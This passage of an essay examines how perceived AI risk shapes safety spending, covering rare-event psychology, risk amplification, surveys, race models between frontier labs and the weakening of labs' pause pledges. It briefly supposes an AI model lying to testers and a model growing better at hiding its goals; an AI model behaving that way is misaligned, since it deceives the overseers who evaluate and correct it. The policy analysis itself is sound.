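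People who sort technologies into "safe" and "might kill everyone" could undervalue AI safety research in particular, because most of what it can offer is a change in probability. Suppose a research programme cut the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent 400 million expected deaths. But someone who considers AI safe wouldn't see a reason to fund the programme, and someone who thinks AI might kill everyone might see little reason to, because AI would stay in the same category at 5 percent.

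### Learning from a clean record

In most of these experiments, people read about a risk. In many real decisions, they judge the risk from experience. When crossing a street, for example, people go by how their earlier crossings went instead of looking up the odds.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two ways of learning. They gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed them one payoff drawn at random from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play once for real money, at two cents a point.

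| The choice | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Losing 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The second row is the most relevant to AI. When students read about the 10 percent chance of a large loss, most accepted the small certain loss to avoid it. When they learned about the same gamble by clicking, 72 percent took the risk. Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn from experience act as if they give rare events too little weight, whereas psychologists had usually found that people give them too much.

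Much of the reason is that small samples often miss rare events. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The students typically clicked about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times per button. With seven clicks, someone has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an event that happens 10 percent of the time. Across all the problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave extra weight to what they had seen most recently.

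The same formula applies to an AI lab. If, for illustration, every new model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a lab that launched 20 models would have an 82 percent chance of avoiding one. Even at 5 percent per launch, it would have a 36 percent chance. Twenty launches without a disaster are decent evidence against a 20 percent risk per launch, because at that risk a lab would avoid disaster only about 1 percent of the time, but they barely help distinguish a 1 percent risk from no risk.

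Treating every launch as a repeat of the same trial makes the clean record look more reassuring than it is. Later models can do more than earlier ones, so a string of harmless chatbots is only limited evidence about the safety of a system that can hack into other companies' computers.

The same danger can look too big to the public and too small to developers. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent reads that number on a website and worries. A doctor has access to the same number, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure. With AI, members of the public are like the parent, since they mostly know about catastrophic risk from descriptions. Developers are more like the doctor, because they have read the descriptions but have also released many products without a catastrophe.

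The experiments give a reason to expect developers to be less worried than people who only read about the risk. But we can't use them to judge which group is closer to the truth, because we know the true seizure rate but not the true chance of an AI catastrophe.

Researchers have long disagreed about what the experiments show. Some argue that the whole effect is sampling error, because people who click a few times and never see the big loss are reasoning well from an unlucky sample. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes this objection and argues that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

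The two explanations suggest different remedies. If sampling error is the only cause, a developer who learns the true odds should correct for it. If people underweight rare events even when they have good information, telling them the odds won't be enough, and later experiments suggest it often isn't. In one, people knew they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a one in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, they switched to the gamble.

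I would not want to lean too hard on students playing for pennies, and nor should anyone who sets a safety budget.

Lab leaders have far more at stake, and some of them thought hard about catastrophic risk before they had launched anything. But product managers, investors and engineers also have a say in the budget, and most of the launches they have seen went fine.

### How a danger spreads through society

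Most people hear about AI risk second-hand or third-hand. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to describe what happens to information about a risk as people pass it on. They wanted to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause a huge public reaction, while serious hazards cause little.

They borrowed the idea of a signal that passes through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, news outlets, campaign groups, government agencies and friends all receive information about a risk, change it and pass it on. Each can make the signal stronger or weaker. Kasperson and colleagues list seven steps. Take a made-up case in which a lab reports that one of its models lied to testers:

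1. People filter the information. A reporter notices the lie and skips the pages about how artificial the test was.
2. They decode it, and decide that "deceptive behaviour" means the model was plotting something.
3. They draw conclusions with the help of mental shortcuts, such as availability.
4. They attach values to it. Perhaps a private company shouldn't be allowed to build such a thing.
5. They talk it over with friends and colleagues, who help them decide what it means.
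6. They form an intention to put up with the risk or do something about it.
7. They act, alone or in a group, or they ignore it.

These reactions have further effects, including new regulation, higher insurance costs, lost sales and damage to similar technologies. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it imposed enormous costs on the whole nuclear industry.

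The same process can make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in basements. Experts can start the process. In 1984, when people were anxious about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused on food and water in its assessment of a pesticide called EDB, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. As a result, the public heard little about EDB in the air. An AI lab that tests its models mainly for the dangers already in the news could make the same mistake.

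The framework is a useful list of places to look, but it doesn't predict much, because either public reaction fits it: panic counts as amplification and indifference as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework."

According to a rival account, cultural theory, people choose what to fear in order to defend the way of life they prefer. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They sorted ways of life into four types (hierarchical, egalitarian, individualist and fatalist) by how tightly social rules bind people and how strongly people belong to a group. An egalitarian who distrusts big corporations will be quick to see danger in what those corporations build, while an individualist will worry more about the regulator.

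Slovic argues that people fear nuclear power because of its features, such as its potential for catastrophe. Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory holds that people's politics shape which technologies they fear. If Slovic is right, a serious AI accident should make most people more worried. Under cultural theory, egalitarians might take the accident as proof that AI companies have too much power, while individualists blame a clumsy regulator, and the two groups could end up further apart on how much to spend on safety.

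In surveys, people's worldviews have helped predict which risks they worry about, but critics have found that the effect is often small. The accounts are partly compatible, since a person's politics could affect how much they dread AI. Kasperson and colleagues thought that each of the competing theories captured part of the truth.

### What surveys find about AI

The American public is fairly worried about AI. For its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 51 percent said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts.

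The affect heuristic and the research on experience would both predict this result, since the experts see more benefit, know the technology first-hand and worry less. But the result could look the same if the experts were simply better informed, or if people who feared AI had chosen another career. The survey can't separate these explanations. It also can't distinguish between kinds of concern, since someone who worries about losing a job to AI and someone who worries about extinction would both answer "concerned".

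A 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults came closer to measuring the trade-off between safety and capability. Eighty percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. However, the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular for its own reasons.

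The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Other respondents got a narrower question, which asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Respondents probably gave it a higher number because a specific story is easier to imagine. AI experts apparently make the same errors of judgment that psychologists have found in other people,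 and neither number should be treated as a measurement of the risk.

In the same survey, about 70 percent of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more or much more than it did at the time. The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, which avoids some confusion about work that does both.

The figure is uncertain because only about 15 percent of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and those who care about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also old for this field, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, most AI researchers thought safety was getting too little attention at a time when the great majority of the field worked on something else.

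### From opinions to budgets

Very little research tests whether these opinions affect actual spending. The law students who said they would pay $211 to remove a tiny cancer risk only had to tick a box. The Gallup respondents accepted slower AI development without learning how much slower, or what they would give up. Sunstein noted the same gap in the wider literature. He thought that people asked about a single risk would probably pay about as much to remove a risk of four in 100,000 as one of seven in 100,000, but he found no clear data on whether employers pay workers more for facing the larger risk.

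To study this well for AI, researchers would need data from several labs, over several years, on how dangerous each lab's decision-makers think AI is and what share of the lab's resources goes to safety. A few chief executives have given their estimates in public, but the labs don't publish their safety budgets. Even with both sets of numbers, a low safety share wouldn't prove that a lab's leaders thought the danger was small. They might think it was very large and still be afraid of losing to a rival that spends less on safety.

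## Why competing companies spend less on safety than they would together

A company's leaders can judge a danger accurately and still refuse to pay to reduce it, and competition makes them less willing to pay. They compare the cost of a safety measure with what an accident would cost the company, even though an AI accident could harm other people far more.

### When a company sees the danger and declines to pay

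Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost it $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion. For $5 billion a year, the company could run a safety programme that cuts the chance to 1 percent.

Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, to the company. The programme costs $5 billion, so the company declines. To society, the same reduction is worth 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the cost. The $9 billion difference comes from the hazard externality, the part of the danger that falls on outsiders. Nobody has misjudged the risk. The chief executive could fully accept the 2 percent figure and still turn the programme down.

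A different perceived risk can change the decision:

| Perceived chance of an accident each year | Worth of the programme to the company | Worth to society | What happens to the $5 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Not worth buying, even for society |
| 2 percent | $1 billion | $10 billion | Society would gain, but the company declines |
| 12 percent | $6 billion | $60 billion | The company pays unprompted |

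The company pays for the programme only if it puts the chance above 10 percent, whereas society would want the programme from 1 percent upwards. The company's leaders could therefore raise their estimate from 2 percent to 8 percent and still spend nothing. Real safety budgets can grow by small amounts, so a more worried company would probably spend somewhat more. But it would still stop when another dollar spent on safety saved it less than a dollar, even if that dollar also saved outsiders nine times as much as it saved the company.

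Companies could do better by acting together. Suppose instead that the accident would cost each of six AI companies $100 billion, whichever one caused it, and cost everyone else a total of $400 billion. The programme would then be worth $1 billion to each company and $6 billion to the six combined, so they would all gain by splitting the bill. Without an agreement, each would rather let another company pay. Even with a perfect agreement, the companies would leave out the $400 billion that falls on outsiders, so they would still turn down some programmes that would benefit society as a whole.

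### Why liability does not close the gap

The standard remedy for an externality is to make companies pay for the harm they do. If the company in the first example expected to pay the full $900 billion in damages, an accident would cost it $1 trillion. The programme would then be worth $10 billion to the company, which would buy it even without a regulator.

A company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the lawyers' term for someone too poor to pay what a court awards. Suppose a company worth $300 billion could spend $5 billion to reduce the risk of a bankrupting accident by one percentage point. It would lose $300 billion in the accident whether the court awarded $900 billion or $9 trillion. The reduction is therefore worth only $3 billion to the company, so it declines to spend the money. Liability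 would make the spending worthwhile only if the company were worth at least $500 billion.

Governments can partly fix this by requiring companies to carry insurance, since insurers would charge careless companies more. This works for cars, but Anthropic has warned that an AI catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. If an accident caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim, rule on it or pay it.

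*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) proposes liability and sharing the winner's prize as remedies for an AI race. In its model of two competitors, liability removes the incentive to deploy recklessly when it equals the combined harm to both, but no company could pay that much for a true catastrophe.

Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an existential catastrophe, but argues that liability would still deter one, because small and enormous accidents stem from the same failure of alignment and a company can't know in advance which it will get. This seems partly right. A company that fears a $200 billion judgment will take precautions against survivable accidents, and some of those will also help against worse ones. But liability gives it no reason to pay for precautions that help only in the worst cases.

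### What a race adds

The company in the example had no rival. In a race, safety work also slows a company down, so a careful company may lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of this.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals the winner's *s*. If it isn't safe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

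A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's safe win as much as its own when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of *n* teams then chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1, where *μ* is how much skill varies and *e* is how much the teams dislike each other. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams would choose 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams would choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 percent. If two teams dislike each other only half as much, they take every precaution and the danger disappears. Doubling *μ* has the same effect, because cutting corners is less likely to change who wins when skill varies a lot.

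Information can raise the chance of disaster. If each team learns its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). With two teams and the same values as before, that is half its capability. The strongest possible team is as careful as it was without the information, and every weaker team is less careful, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

If the teams can also see each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up, divided by *e*. In this example, the average danger stays at 67 percent, but the danger in a given race now depends heavily on how close the race is. A leader ahead by 0.05 has a 95 percent chance of causing a disaster.

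Enmity toward rivals is also a matter of perception, and people in the industry have encouraged it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that both Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing human-level AI before authoritarian ones. A lab that believes this, whether or not it is true, will accept more danger to avoid losing. A lab's safety effort therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is compared with its rivals.

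The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that each team makes one choice and can't respond to the others, that no government can intervene, and that one team wins everything.

### Li Gan's model of racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between three frontier labs during a takeoff period. This period starts when AI can automate the engineering work behind AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

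In the model, compute doubles every six months, and each lab chooses what share of it to put into capability research. That research raises capability at an accelerating rate, because better AI models help build their successors. Every lab always gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research, so safety knowledge also builds up. A year of safety research at that rate cuts the danger of every later AI model to 36 percent of what it would have been.

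Danger comes from using a capable model, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one that nobody yet understands. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra research time far outweighs the risk from longer exposure.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

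A lab will accept another month of delay if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the necessary amount a hurdle. For a racing lab, the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later), *κ* is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. For a common rule that binds all the labs and maximises their joint payoff, the hurdle is just *r*, or 0.25 percent.

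The difference has two causes. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. The contest has no effect under a common rule, because some lab will win the prize whatever the pace.

| Who sets the pace | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
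| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Safety compute is the same in every row, so the model is about the pace of development, not the size of the safety budget. But racing labs put ten times as much compute into capability research as into safety research, while under the common rule safety research gets about 80 times as much as capability research. Nearly all the remaining compute under that rule goes to serving customers.

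How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize.

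One lab achieves little by holding back alone. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. The careful lab gives up most of its chance at the prize and is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the other two.

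Safety audits alone don't slow the race either, because each lab still gains as much as before from finishing early. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety audits but doesn't limit their speed. Suppose audits pushed every lab to raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would then raise capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

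Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. Several inputs, including the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. The contest then explains only 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality matters more than the prize.

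Gan's model also assumes the strength of the competition between labs. It starts from racing labs putting half their compute into capability research, then sets the value of finishing early so that they would choose that split. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of the head start would produce that split.

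The model's most important assumption is probably that safety researchers make good use of extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the takeoff and the benefits and losses of everyone outside the labs. Counting the public's losses in a catastrophe would favour an even slower pace. But a rule that nearly stopped capability research for five years would also delay cures that patients need, and counting those and other delayed benefits would favour a faster pace.

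### Whether more danger stops a race

In Gan's model, labs race despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a high enough risk can stop a race, even between two companies that care only about their own profits.

Each company in the model chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can strike only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. Each company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

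Whether the companies race depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race. A company that races forever earns at least what it would earn if both raced, because its rival can't go any faster, and at this level of risk that is more than it would earn from pacing.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can persist. Each company does best by matching what it expects the other to do.
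- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can persist but permanent racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, but that loss is enough to keep the race going.

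The middle range matters most for the link between perceived risk and safety. Two companies in that range could agree completely about the danger and still either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. To slow down, each would need to be convinced that AI is dangerous and have a reason to believe that the other will slow down too.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies that pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model move only as fast as safety progresses, so faster safety progress speeds them up too. This fits with Gan's finding that labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, and so lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit. In both models, better safety research increases both safety and speed.

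Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the labs could shorten this delay. This makes the first step of Amodei's pacing plan, which was to let such evaluators into Anthropic, seem more than symbolic.

Information helps here because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that breaks away, but only if they see it happen. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where information hurt, teams learn who is ahead but can't respond to each other's choices, so they use the knowledge only to judge how much they need to gamble.

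Trust matters as well as visibility. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies companies that cannot restart once they stop.

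If each company thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other moderately, they may either stop at once or race until there is a disaster. Companies benefit from being able to see quickly whether a rival has stopped, but a partial improvement in that speed can backfire because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

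Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AI soon, with a 20 percent chance of ruin for everyone. If deploying its own system first carries the same risk, the company faces the same expected loss from ruin either way, so only the prize affects its decision. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region." A worse catastrophe makes this region larger because companies expect to lose by more of their deployments but still go ahead with them.

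The disagreement is over whether holding back can change the total danger. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will continue regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival may slow down in response, or a leading company may be able to gain a period of safety by slowing down on its own. If labs share Tan's assumptions, even accurate warnings about extinction won't persuade them to stop.

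### The retreat from pause pledges

Several frontier labs publicly promised to stop if their models became too dangerous, and later weakened those promises. This gives researchers an unusually direct way to test these theories.

Anthropic made the best-known pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures.

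The third version dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", because the overall danger depends on every developer, not just one. One executive told *Time* that making commitments alone didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This reasoning is very close to Gan's result about one restrained lab.

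Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the change. The first was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The second was that it was much harder than the company expected to tell whether a model had reached a given capability level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Without clear evidence, Anthropic found it hard to convince governments and other companies to act too.

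The pledge may also have distorted Anthropic's own judgment of risk. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company saw a perverse incentive in the old policy. Deciding that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to reach that conclusion. Most of this section treats perceived risk as a cause of safety spending, but here the cost of safety could influence how much risk people were willing to recognize.

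The pledge had never been as firm as many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version's exception was much broader and could apply whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it was a binding commitment.

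The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The institute warned that conditions like this, which its reviewers saw across all the developers, encourage a race to the bottom.

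The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But the companies' published policies show the changes, regardless of the grades.

The retreat fits the theory that competition discourages safety, but it is not strong evidence for it. A company that never meant to pause would also make the promise while the threshold was far away, drop it as the threshold came closer, and blame its competitors. Before the retreat, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

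If companies underspend on safety because of a collective action problem, rules that bind them all would solve it, so one test of that explanation is whether a company supports such rules. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation lagged behind what its own argument implied. In September, Amodei called for coordinated limits on the pace of development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the call. Their support makes the companies' explanation more believable, though supporting a rule in principle is much easier than obeying it.

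Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it had introduced by itself at a reasonable cost. It dropped its unilateral commitment to future measures that might be extremely expensive or impossible for one company, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments. This is roughly how the company in the worked example behaves, paying for safety when it is cheap enough and leaving the expensive programme to a collective that doesn't exist yet.

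### The case that safety sells

Competition can also increase safety spending. Customers don't want a product that embarrasses them, so a company with safer AI can win business from its rivals.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The businesses might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally makes a costly mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such mistakes rarer.

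Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their and the supplier's combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Part of its gain comes at their expense, which it ignores when deciding how much to spend. Labs competing for the prize in Gan's model also ignore their rivals' losses, but they take business by being faster. Whether competition helps or hurts safety therefore depends largely on what wins customers.

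The supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety because it gets only part of the benefit of a safer model, through the fees it negotiates with the agencies. It may therefore spend too little. Frontier labs are in the supplier's position in the AI industry. A legal minimum for safety would raise spending in Tsoy's model, but a strict one would cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

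Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks from the model, which covers only everyday failures. A travel agency and its customers will notice bad legal advice. The agency is unlikely to notice that its supplier's next AI model has become slightly better at hiding its goals, and wouldn't suffer most of any resulting harm. So "safety sells" is a good argument that companies will pay to make chatbots reliable, but a weak one that they will pay enough to prevent disasters.

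Companies can also copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. California, New York and the European Union then wrote laws that drew on the idea. In the new version, Anthropic also promises a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. These are real gains, but rivals that adopted similar pledges can just as easily follow the retreat from them.

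Some critics deny that companies or countries are stuck in a race at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, set out the usual argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Suppose the danger of AI lowers the payoff of a lone racer from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Each side should now hold back if it expects the other to, since that yields 3 rather than 2, but should still race if it expects the other to race, since that yields 1 rather than 0. Tan describes a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

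In this version of the game, if both sides come to see racing as dangerous enough, it makes sense for each to hold back when the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner's advantage may be smaller than people assume, and that one side can influence whether the other races. They think it is implausible that a rival is certain to race, which is the case where racing might make sense, and that treating a rival as committed to racing can help make it race.

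The labs have recently said they would slow down if others did, which fits this game better than the prisoner's dilemma, but none has offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute found that every lab leader's call for a possible pause was conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. The proposals didn't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

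## How accidents changed safety spending before AI

After a bad enough accident, even competing companies might spend more on safety, because an accident can convince people that a danger is real and make it expensive to ignore. Other hazards have a much longer record of accidents than AI does. Their history gives some evidence of whether spending after a disaster goes to preventing the next one, and how long that spending lasts.

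### Voters reward relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters or for helping afterwards. They matched election results with federal spending and disaster damage in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included grants for clearing debris and payments to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They compared each county with itself in other election years, so permanent differences between places, such as lying on a flood plain, wouldn't distort the results.

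Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Overall, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so $6.7 million of extra spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage in a single cycle, or about $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and after allowing for wear and interest, Healy and Malhotra estimated the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

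The estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar in a single cycle. It is also an average over past projects, and if officials funded the best projects first, the next dollar would save less. But even $1.60 would be a good return, and the government was spending very little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, about 16 times as much.

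Counties with more disaster damage got more relief spending, but not significantly more preparedness spending. Over the whole period, relief spending grew from $5 to $68 per person per election cycle, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 (not counting a large firefighting programme that was mostly about terrorism).

Voters seem to reward money they receive personally. They responded to relief that went directly to individuals, but not to relief that helped a whole community, such as debris removal, and most preparedness spending is of the second kind. Impatience doesn't explain the votes well, since voters ignored even the preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters have even less reason to reward safety research, because it pays them nothing and nobody can point to a catastrophe it prevented.

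Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for severe weather damage but react far more strongly to how officials respond. Judging leaders by their response is fairer than blaming them for the weather, but it still gives a president a better reason to respond well than to prepare.

### Homeowners buy insurance and then drop it

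American homeowners decide every year whether to buy flood insurance, so their purchases track how worried they are about floods. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a community that has just flooded. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that the number of policies jumps after a flood and then falls back to its earlier level.

The number of insured homes peaked at 9 percent above its pre-flood level in the year after the flood. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When the same town flooded again, the pattern repeated.

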